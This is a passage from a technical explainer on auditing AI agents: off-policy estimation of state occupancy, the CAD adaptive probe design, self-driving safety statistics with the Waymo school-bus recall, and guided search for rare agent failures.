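Another of their tests shows what happens when an auditor estimates long-run occupancy instead of occupancy within an episode. The agent starts in one state and eventually moves to another that it can't leave. In the long run it spends all its time in the second state, but in a 64-step episode it may not get there until late. The long-run estimator didn't become more accurate with more episodes, because it was estimating a different quantity.

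Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with an earlier method that relies on the flow equation and on action ratios. On a taxi task small enough to solve exactly, the two were about equally accurate. With neural networks, on pole-balancing and robot-arm tasks, DualDICE gave stable estimates that improved as the logging policy came closer to the target. The earlier method was erratic, especially when it had to estimate the logging policy, and it learned nothing useful on the robot arm. Replacing the square ½x² in the DualDICE objective with ⅔|x|^(3/2) gave smaller errors, so they used that version for the pole and arm tasks.

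The more recent *SEMDICE*, by Lee and colleagues, uses the ratios to find a policy that spreads its time as evenly as possible over all states, with a penalty for moving too far from the log. It obtains the ratios from a single minimisation, without DualDICE's second function, and its formulation extends to the undiscounted case. The practical version replaces an expectation with a single next state, which is exact only in a deterministic environment. The method also produces its own target policy, so an auditor can't use it to check one that an operator supplies. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) adds probes to improve the log instead of the estimator.

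### When the log lacks what the target policy does

Every method above assumes coverage, meaning that the log contains every state-action pair the target policy visits, often enough to be useful. Suppose the old version of the robot had always left the crossing at the next step, while the new version stays there with probability 0.9. The log would then contain no example of staying. As with the two-state robot and its slow-recovering twin, no estimator could determine from this log whether a robot that stays simply waits or gets hit by a forklift. A longer log wouldn't help here, because the old version never stays.

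If staying leads to a collision and the log contains no collisions, a density-ratio estimate of the time spent in collisions is exactly zero, because reweighting can't add missing states.

The plug-in method has to divide zero by zero, so its estimate depends on the auditor's guess about where staying in B leads. If staying really keeps the robot in B, the new version spends 50% of its time there. The estimate is 15% if the auditor assumes that staying leads to A or B with equal probability, and 9% if they assume it always leads to A.

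When the log is missing actions, the shares estimated by marginalized importance sampling can add up to less than 1, but rescaling can hide this warning sign. The only logged action in B is leaving, with an action ratio of 0.1, so the estimated probabilities out of B add up to 0.1 instead of 1. By the tenth step, the estimated shares add up to 0.47. The version that Xie and colleagues tested rescales the shares to add up to 1, which would put B at about 10%. If staying keeps the robot in B, the true share at that step is 43%.

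The auditor can learn more by not rescaling. Apart from sampling error, the missing 0.53 is the probability that the target policy has done something the log doesn't contain by the tenth step. B's share before rescaling is 4.7%, so its true share at that step lies between 4.7% and 57.3%. This range is wide because the log contains little relevant data. By the same reasoning, the probability that the robot is in a collision at that step is at most 53%.

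Coverage fails easily when the logging policy is deterministic. If an agent always takes the action it rates highest, any update that changes its choice in some state leads to a state-action pair that isn't in the log. To check for this, the auditor can take each logged state and add up the target policy's probabilities for all actions recorded there. At the crossing the sum is 0.1, so the log has no evidence about 90% of the new version's choices there. This check can't cover states that the old version never reached.

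### Limiting the weights

The log may also contain too few visits to a state to give a useful estimate. Suppose the old version spends one step in a million in a hazard and the new version spends one in a thousand, so the density ratio is 1,000. As with the parcel robot's collisions, a log of 100,000 steps will usually contain no visits to the hazard, which gives an estimate of zero. If it does contain any, the estimate will be at least ten times too high.

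A common remedy is to truncate the ratios at a maximum, so a few steps can't dominate the average. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) studies this for cases in which the ratio has no upper limit. One of its examples is a queue that gets busier under the target policy.

In a standard model of such a queue, the share of time with k parcels waiting or in service is (1 − ℓ)ℓ^k, where the load ℓ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If the load rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the density ratio is 0.4 × 1.6^k, which is about 44 for ten parcels and over 4,800 for twenty. With an original load of 0.5, the average squared ratio is infinite for any new load above about 0.71. For a new load of 0.8, truncating the ratios at 50 reduces this average to 5.3, which makes the estimates much more stable.

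Truncating the ratios biases the estimates, most severely for states that are rare in the log but much more common under the target policy. Suppose the queue becomes dangerous at 20 parcels, which happens in about one step in a million at the old load and 1.2% of steps at the new one. With ratios truncated at 50, the estimated share is about 0.005%, more than 200 times too low. The estimate for an empty queue hardly changes.

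Mehrabi and Wager reduce this bias by combining the ratios with a prediction of future cost. For discounted occupancy, their estimate is

(1 − γ) v̂(s₀) + average over the log of min(ŵ(s), C) × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × [r + γv̂(s′) − q̂(s, a)]

r is the recorded cost of the step, or 1 if the step is in the hazard and 0 otherwise. q̂(s, a) predicts the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the target policy, and v̂ is the average of q̂ over the target policy's choices of action. C is the maximum ratio allowed. The first term averages the prediction over starting states, and the second corrects that average using the prediction's errors on logged steps. Without truncation, the estimate is right on average if either the ratios or the predictions are correct, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. Truncation affects only the correction, so it adds little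 bias if the predictions are good.

With a suitable maximum, the error shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the log's length if the average squared ratio is finite. If that average is infinite, the estimate still approaches the true value, but more slowly. These results assume that the logging policy is known, the action ratios are limited, and both the predictions and the estimated ratios are reasonably accurate. For the dangerous queue, the auditor would have to predict what happens at 20 parcels from a log in which the queue almost never gets that long.

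## A grid world and a driving simulator: adding chosen trials to a log

Reweighting a log cannot add data on actions that the old version of the agent never took. If the auditor can run the agent, probes can fill some of these gaps. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, by Zhenghan Li, Xuan Bi and Jie Ding, presents a method called CAD (Flow-Constrained Audit Design), which chooses probes to complement the log instead of taking the obvious approach of running the target policy.

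### The mismatch Ψ

CAD judges a dataset by how badly it matches the target policy's occupancy d_π:

Ψ = Σ d_π(s, a)² / q(s, a), with the sum over all state-action pairs

Here q is the pair's share of the combined data. If a fraction α of the trajectories are probes, q is (1 − α) times the pair's share of the log plus α times its share of the probes. Ψ equals 1 when the combined data match the target policy exactly and is larger otherwise.

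Suppose the agent has two states, A and B. B takes up 1% of the log but 50% of the target policy's time. Ignoring actions, the log alone gives

Ψ = 0.5² / 0.99 + 0.5² / 0.01 = 25.3

and almost all of this comes from B. Replacing a tenth of the data with probes helps a great deal, and it matters which probes the auditor runs:

| Data | Share of B in the data | Ψ | Effective sample size of 1,000 independent observations |
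|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 1% | 25.3 | 40 |
| 90% log, 10% target policy | 5.9% | 4.5 | 222 |
| 90% log, 10% probes that stay in B | 10.9% | 2.6 | 388 |

Running the target policy wastes half of each probe on A, which the log already covers well.

The last column is the number of observations divided by Ψ, because Ψ is the average squared density ratio over the combined data. Li, Bi and Ding prove that, for a fixed probe policy, the mean squared error of the estimated discounted reward is at most a constant times Ψ/n. Steps within a trajectory may depend on each other, since n counts trajectories. The proof requires the relative error of every estimated occupancy to shrink like 1/√n, which is hard to achieve for pairs that rarely appear in the data.

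Probes can add visits but can't remove the ones already in the log. Since A takes up 99% of the log and only 50% of the target policy's time, an exact match is possible only if probes make up at least 49.5% of the data, or about 980 probes for 1,000 logged trajectories. With fewer probes, Ψ stays above 1. With the best design, Ψ is at most 1/α, where α is the probes' share of the data, because running the target policy as the probe already achieves that. For example, if a tenth of the data are probes, the best design keeps Ψ at or below 10 however poor the log is.

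### Where a probe can go

A probe can spend all its time in B only if it starts there. Most robots start at a dock and have to drive to the place the auditor is interested in. If the robot starts in A, moves to B at the first step and stays there, its discounted share of time in B is 90% with γ = 0.9, and Ψ is 2.8 instead of 2.6. The loss is larger if the robot can reach a state only by a long or uncertain route.

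CAD therefore considers only probe occupancies that satisfy the discounted flow equation. Every solution x of that equation is the occupancy of some policy, which the auditor recovers by dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in state s.

For a small number of probes, the problem is nearly the same as training an agent whose reward is the squared density ratio. In the example, the agent would receive 2,500 for each step in B and 0.26 for each step in A. It would cross a long stretch of familiar states to reach a large enough gap in the log. This approximation holds only when the log contains every pair that the target policy visits, because otherwise the ratio is infinite.

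### One round at a time

The auditor usually doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities, so CAD estimates them and corrects the estimates as probes come in. It divides the budget into rounds, three in all of Li, Bi and Ding's experiments. Each round has four steps:

1. Count the transitions in all the data so far to estimate where each action leads. For a pair with no recorded transition, assume that every state is equally likely to come next.
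2. Follow the target policy through these estimated transitions, from the starting state onwards, to estimate its occupancy d̂_π.
3. Find the probe occupancy x that satisfies the estimated flow equation and minimises Σ d̂_π(s, a)² / (Â(s, a) + B_k x(s, a) + ε). Â is the pair's share of the data so far multiplied by the number of trajectories, B_k is the number of probes in this round, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
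4. Turn x into a policy, run it for B_k trajectories, and add them to the data.

The third step is a convex problem, so standard software can find the best solution. After the final round, the auditor estimates the occupancies again and weights each step of the log and the probes by d̂_π / (q̂ + λ), where λ is another small constant.

The earlier robot whose old version never stayed at the crossing shows why several rounds help. With no record of staying, CAD uses its default guess and estimates that the new version spends about 15% of its time there in the long run. With 1,000 logged trajectories and ε = 10⁻⁶, staying at the crossing contributes about 19,000 to the sum in the third step, and every other pair contributes less than 0.001. In the first probes, the robot therefore drives to the crossing and stays. If staying keeps it there, a single recorded attempt corrects the estimate from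 15% to 50%, and the next round starts from that figure. More rounds allow more corrections but leave fewer probes for each round.

Because each round depends on the data from earlier rounds, Li, Bi and Ding prove a separate error bound for the full procedure. One of its terms is 96ℓ²/(n²λ²), where ℓ is a logarithmic factor greater than 1. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the value in their grid-world experiment, and n = 300 trajectories, this term alone exceeds a billion. The theorem shows that the estimate converges under suitable conditions as the data grow, but it gives no practical guarantee for an audit of this size, so the evidence that CAD works with few probes comes from experiments.

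### The grid world

The simplest experiment uses a five-by-three grid of 15 states. A wall blocks the direct path from the start to the goal, so the agent has to go around it through the bottom row. On one step in ten, the environment replaces the chosen action with a random one. The agent earns 1 for each step at the goal, where it remains once it arrives, and loses 0.01 for each step elsewhere. Trajectories last 20 steps, with γ = 0.97.

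The logging policy moves at random with a preference for going left, so it rarely gets past the wall. The target policy heads for the goal and earns 3.016 on average. Li, Bi and Ding repeated each setting 50 times. With 100 logged trajectories, the density-ratio estimate from the log alone has a mean squared error of 8.81, only slightly better than the 9.10 from always estimating zero.

Probes reduce the error quickly if they go to the right places:

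| Probes added to 100 logged trajectories | Random actions | Target policy | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.494 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 7.411 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 3.866 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.431 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

Five CAD probes bring the typical error down to about 0.29, a tenth of the true value. Increasing the log from 100 to 500 trajectories without probes only reduces the mean squared error to 5.67. But the target policy needs only 10 to 20 probes to match five CAD probes, so CAD takes about a dozen fewer runs in this task. With 200 logged trajectories and 100 probes, the target policy is slightly ahead, at 0.006 against 0.008 for CAD.

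The task also suits a criterion that, like CAD, ignores reward. Nearly all the reward comes from the goal, so the goal is the state that matters most to the answer. The target policy spends about a fifth of its discounted time there, but the goal is rare in the log, and CAD is designed to find states with this mismatch.

### LunarLander

LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft with four actions and a state of eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. The logging policy is a trained landing policy. The target policy is the same except at low altitude, where it fires a side engine with probability 0.2 instead of taking its usual action. This makes the spacecraft drift into states that the log rarely contains. The target policy's average discounted reward is about 14.

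CAD groups the states into 160 cells and divides each state's weight among the four nearest cells. Five neural networks learn to predict the next state, and each simulates 500 episodes of the target policy to estimate the policy's occupancy. The rest of the procedure works on cells instead of states.

With 1,000 logged episodes, the log alone gives a mean squared error of 121. Adding ten probes reduces this to 113 with the target policy and 63 with CAD, and adding 200 reduces it to 55 with the target policy and 24 with CAD. CAD did better than target-policy probes in all 15 settings, a clearer advantage than in the grid world. Even so, a mean squared error of 24 means the estimate is typically off by about 5 when the true value is 14.

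A better estimator can sometimes replace a few probes. With 5,000 logged episodes, a doubly robust estimate from the log alone has an error of 66.5, slightly below CAD's 70.2 with ten added probes (0.2% of the combined data). With 20 probes, CAD has the lower error, at 62.9.

### Driving on Waymo logs

The third experiment uses logs of human drivers to audit a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The logs come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records about nine seconds of traffic per scenario at ten frames per second. The probes run in Waymax, a driving simulator, and the reward is a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. CAD groups the states into 40 cells and the controls into 25.

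The table gives the root mean squared error, multiplied by 100, over 50 repetitions:

| Logged trajectories | Probes | Log alone | Target policy | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 2.07 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

In the last row, running the target policy did better than CAD. The difference of 0.17 may be due to chance, since the two figures have standard errors of 0.12 and 0.18. In both settings where probes make up a sixth of the data (200 with 1,000 logged trajectories, and 100 with 500), the two methods are about equally accurate.

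The result is weak evidence about serious accidents. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps per second, the first two seconds of each scenario carry 88% of the weight, so a collision in the eighth second barely affects the value. The grid of controls also covers only the 1st to the 99th percentile of logged controls, and CAD assigns anything more extreme to the nearest cell, so an emergency swerve can share a cell with a sharp but ordinary turn.

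Coarse cells can cause an error that more data won't remove. Suppose that in one cell the human drivers have only near misses, while the target policy also has collisions. CAD gives the human drivers' steps the same weight as the probes' steps in that cell, so it underestimates the penalty. Li, Bi and Ding's bound for continuous states includes a term for such differences in average reward, and the term doesn't shrink as the data grow.

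### When to run the target policy instead

Without a log, the probe occupancy that minimises Ψ would be the target policy's own. CAD does better than the target policy only because it compensates for a lopsided log, so its advantage shrinks as probes make up more of the data. With a large budget and a small log, the auditor may as well run the target policy, which doesn't require an environment model to choose probes. Even a modest share of target-policy data helps many estimators. When *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) mixed such data into a log with very little coverage, most of the methods it tested improved as the share grew.

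Other researchers have found that the target policy is not the best source of data even without a log to complement. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the general problem as a search for the data-collecting policy that gives the estimate the lowest variance. For a single decision in which each action has a fixed reward, that policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

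(target policy's probability of the action) × (size of its reward)

and so avoids spending trials on actions that contribute nothing to the average. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (2023) derives a lowest-variance policy for longer tasks and learns it from an existing log.

Such designs depend on knowing the rewards in advance. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a trade-off in which concentrating on high-reward actions lowers the variance but may leave the data without other actions that the target policy takes. CAD avoids this risk by leaving reward out of Ψ. The auditor can also use the same probes for several measures of harm, including ones devised after the trials. However, leaving out reward also means that CAD doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

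### Rare hazards attract few probes

CAD gives little weight to rare hazards. In theory, a pair that the target policy visits and the data lack makes Ψ infinite, however small its occupancy, but even a tiny share of the data makes a rare pair's contribution negligible. A hazard with a target occupancy of one in a million and the same share of the data adds only one millionth to Ψ. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it adds no more than that to the sum that CAD minimises, even when the data contain no visits to it.

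Li, Bi and Ding derive the best design for an auditor who can start a probe in any state. In this design, probes never raise a pair's share of the combined data above its occupancy under the target policy. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 logged trajectories and 100 probes, all 100 steps long, and the one-in-a-million hazard never appears in the log. The probes would then visit the hazard at most 0.11 times on average, so about nine audits in ten would miss it.

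CAD may also miss the hazard entirely. If the log contains 500 cases of braking on a wet floor and none led to a collision, CAD estimates a zero probability of collision after braking. Unless the agent can reach a collision another way, the estimated occupancy of the collision state is also zero, and no probe targets it. The default guess about unknown transitions doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to actions that nobody has tried.

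To minimise the error in expected harm, the auditor would replace d_π² in Ψ with d_π² × c², where c is the harm a step causes. Without flow constraints, the best data would then contain each pair in proportion to its occupancy times its harm. Collisions with workers would make up 98% of the steps in the parcel robot's data, compared with one in a million under the target policy.

The error bound for CAD doesn't make up for this, because it depends on the largest possible cost. With a perfect match, a maximum cost of $1,000,000 per step and a million independent trajectories, the bound on the standard error of the estimated harm is about $1,000 per step, while the parcel robot's true expected harm was $1.025. Li, Bi and Ding say that probing for the worst outcomes will need a different objective, and they leave it to future work. An auditor who wants to find failures rather than estimate an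 average has to search for them directly.

### Probes that cause harm

A design that concentrates on costly states can be dangerous to run. Suppose an agent has a 0.001 probability of taking an action that does $1,000 of damage, and its other actions do none. Running the target policy does $1 of damage per trial on average. The design with the lowest variance takes the harmful action every time and gives each result a weight of 0.001. A single trial then gives the correct estimate of $1 but does $1,000 of damage.

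CAD ignores cost, so it doesn't seek out damage in this way, but it doesn't prevent damage either. At the crossing, it would make the robot stay where a forklift might hit it, because no earlier robot had stayed there. This was harmless in the driving experiment because all the probes ran in a simulator.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem in a grid world with 1,000 states. The offline-data-informed design, which aims only for low variance, incurred 1.6 times the target policy's safety cost per trajectory. They then required the data-collecting policy's expected future safety cost from every state to be no higher than the target policy's. This constrained design incurred 0.86 times the target policy's safety cost and was almost as accurate per trajectory as the unconstrained one. In three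 of five simulated robot tasks, the unconstrained design incurred more safety cost than the target policy to reach the same accuracy, while the constrained design incurred less in all five.

The limit works well when the informative actions are different from the harmful ones. In the example with the $1,000 action, the same action is both informative and harmful, so the limit allows it at most once in a thousand trials, and the best permitted design is the target policy itself.

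Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, prove that this conflict can prevent any algorithm that respects the safety limit from matching the accuracy of the best unconstrained design. In their example, the auditor chooses among three actions, one of which has a safety score of zero and a reward variance 250 times that of the others. The total safety score must stay within a set tolerance of what a known safe action would have achieved. If the target policy chooses all three actions equally often, the most accurate design takes the unsafe action in 89% of trials, but a tolerance of 10% allows it in at most a quarter.

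An auditor could also account for danger by including expected damage in the cost of each data-collecting policy. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (2026) studies how to divide a budget among several such policies when their costs differ.

Any such penalty or limit requires an estimate of the damage before the trial. Chen and colleagues learn this estimate from the existing log and recommend falling back on the target policy when that log is too small. If the log doesn't contain a hazard, the estimated damage from it may be zero, so a probe that leads straight to it can satisfy the safety limit. CAD directs its probes to the parts of the environment where the log has the least information about what can go wrong. Before running them on a real robot, the auditor needs some other protection, such as a speed limit, a barrier or a person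 with a stop button.

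## Self-driving cars: failures too rare to find by driving

Li, Bi and Ding designed their probes to estimate an average and left the search for the worst outcomes to future work. Self-driving cars show why an auditor needs that search. Fatal crashes are so rare that even operators' logs of hundreds of millions of miles contain little evidence about them.

### How far a car has to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to show that it is safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the rule of three, treating each mile as a trial, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years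 to cover that distance.

Even a car that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would get through 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, and a car with a tenth of their rate would do so 74% of the time. One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

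Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate within 20% at 95% confidence, testers need (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. If a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, it takes about 5 billion miles to show this with Kalra and Paddock's significance test, and the test succeeds only about half the time. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. But real cars do have injury crashes, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

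### What Waymo has published

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

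| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These figures judge the driving software by its results on the road, however the company trained it. RAND's arithmetic does the same.

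The first row implies about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is too large to be explained by chance. But the row combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't be used to answer RAND's question about deaths. The distance is also slightly short of the 275 million miles needed even if nobody had died. RAND's benchmark covers all roads, including the freeways that Waymo's leaves out.

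Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 in the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A driver as safe as the average human would have a 15% chance of having none over that distance.

The human figures are also estimates. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo says no perfect comparison is available.

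The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

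An average over 271 million miles also combines many versions of the software. At the time of Waymo's update at about 170 million miles, the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it could cover the 275 million miles RAND's test needs in about 16 months, but the policy changes over that time. A version that runs for three months collects about 50 million miles, less than a fifth of the required distance.

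Averages also hide differences between situations. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an argument by Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations.

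### The stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, a media report from Atlanta described a Waymo car, with nobody in it to take over, that drove around such a bus. The car passed the bus's crossing arm near children who were getting off, and then passed the stop arm.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025. In its opening document, NHTSA noted that Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, and concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high." An auditor who estimates missing mass reasons in much the same way, since an event found once by chance has probably happened at other times too.

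NHTSA was right. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at the times the Austin district had requested, and whether it had a software fix. NHTSA followed with a formal request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), on 3 December. Two days later Waymo said it would file a voluntary recall. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo, in the same statement, cited its record of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers.

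Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off before it had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. The fault affected software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that every car had the new software by 17 November, three weeks before Waymo filed the recall.

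The incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, says it is examining cases in Austin, including ones on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency did so because "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

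### What the crash average could not show

Waymo's crash figures come from reports of physical contact, so they don't include cars that pass a bus without touching anything. The bus incidents therefore don't contradict those figures. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The purchasing log had a similar gap because none of its 668 states separated payments for delivered goods from payments for goods that never arrived.

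The average improved during this period. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million, before the figure reached 95% at 271 million. An auditor who watched only this number would have seen steady progress and missed the rare but dangerous cases in which the cars were still passing stopped buses.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. If the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta were independent and none led to a collision, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision per pass is still about 11%.

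The violations also don't establish a failure rate, because nobody has published how often the cars meet a stopped bus. Suppose the fleet drove 30 million miles while the 25 violations happened. If it met a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles, it failed in 0.8% of 3,000 encounters. If it met one every 100,000 miles, it failed in 8% of 300. Both percentages would be too low if other school districts had violations that nobody recorded.

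The same problem affects the judgement on the remedy. At two million miles a week, Waymo drove about 25 million miles between 20 August and 17 November 2025. It drove roughly 135 million more by the end of June 2026. If the remedy had changed nothing and the cars had met buses equally often per mile, about five in six incidents would have happened after it. A share just over half would mean that the rate per mile had fallen to about a fifth. "A majority" could describe either share. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the total count isn't public.

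NHTSA's statement shows that the fix didn't eliminate the problem. Waymo has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

### Learning where an agent fails

Once Waymo knew about the problem with stopped buses, it could test its software on them in a simulator as often as it liked. Finding a dangerous situation before it appears on the road is much harder. Random simulation avoids the danger and expense of road tests, but it still needs an enormous number of trials to find rare failures.

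In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed an early solution. Each trial either ends in failure or doesn't, and they split it into a starting condition, which the tester can choose, and later random events, which the tester can't control. For a simulated car, the starting condition is the shape of the track.

If the tester knew the failure probability f(x) for every starting condition x, the fastest way to find a failure would be to repeatedly run the condition with the highest f(x). But learning f requires examples of failure, and a reliable agent produces very few. One simulated humanoid, trained for about 300,000 trials to stand without falling over, then fell about once in 110,000 trials.

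Uesato and colleagues therefore learned f from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often:

1. While the agent is training, record the starting condition of each trial, whether the agent failed, and how far its training had progressed. If the agent adds random actions in order to explore, record how random they were.
2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the version of the agent.
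3. To test the finished agent, draw a batch of starting conditions at random and run only the one with the highest predicted failure probability.
4. Repeat with new batches until the agent fails.

Drawing new batches protects against errors in the predictor. If the tester always ran the condition with the highest prediction and that prediction was wrong, the search could repeat a harmless trial forever.

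To see why weaker agents can help, suppose the failure probability is g(x) × h, where g(x) is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the weakness of the agent. A version that fails 100 times as often as the finished agent provides 100 times as many failures for learning g in the same number of runs. The predictor may misjudge h for the finished agent, but this doesn't affect the search, because the error multiplies every prediction by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking.

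### How many trials the search needed

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each of two tasks. In the first, a simulated car had to drive without hitting a wall. The second was the standing humanoid. The table gives the expected number of trials until the first failure, as the median over the five agents with the range in brackets:

| Task | Random starting conditions | Conditions chosen by the predictor | Median reduction |
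|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times |

Testers would need to run more than 300,000 random trials of the median humanoid, more than the agent used in training, to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall. Most developers test agents for much less time than they train them, so they would probably see no falls and might conclude that the agent never falls.

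On the humanoid task, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The search guided by the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

They also tried a simpler search that reran the starting conditions from failed training trials, beginning with the most recent. For the humanoid, this search took a median of about 10,000 trials to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle every condition in which it had fallen before but could still fall in others. An auditor who retests only known incidents after a software fix could miss remaining failures in the same way.

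The predictor generalises beyond the exact conditions of earlier failures, but it assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient when the failures look nothing alike. For example, if a new feature in a late software release made a car move off too early at a stopped school bus, and older versions had waited correctly, a predictor trained on the older versions would rate stopped buses as safe.

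The simulator also has to be able to generate the dangerous situation, because the search only selects from starting conditions that the simulator can generate. If the simulator has no school buses, the search will never test how the car behaves around them.

### From finding a failure to estimating its probability

A search can find a failure without revealing how often it happens. Testing only the hardest conditions greatly overstates how often an agent fails, so the auditor has to correct for the choice of tests. Importance sampling does this, as it did for logs of an older policy. Each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the natural probability of the starting condition and q(x) is the probability that the tester selects it. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trials. The tester must have some chance of selecting every condition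 in which the agent can fail.

Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). If the failure probability f(x) is 100 times higher for one condition than for another, the first should therefore appear only ten times as often relative to its natural frequency. The square root arises because the same starting condition can end in failure or success. The tests should follow the standard deviation of the outcome, which is about √f when f is small.

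To choose conditions this way, the tester draws one from the natural distribution and accepts it with probability √f(x), using the predictor in place of the unknown f. Rejected conditions take almost no compute because the simulator never runs them.

The goal was to estimate the true failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. On the driving task this took 750 trials with the predictor and 11,000 without it. On the humanoid task it took 15,000 with it and 510,000 without it. The predictor therefore cut the number of trials by factors of about 14 and 34, far less than in the search for a first failure. An estimate has to account for every weakness, not just the first one a search finds.

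Guided testing also made it easier to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so they could not rank those 36 from the results. With the predictor, they could select an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

If the predictor gives a dangerous condition too low a score, the tester will rarely select it, and the estimated failure probability will usually be too low. Occasionally the tester does select it and the agent fails, and that one heavily weighted trial makes the estimate far too high. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of trials compared with random testing alone.

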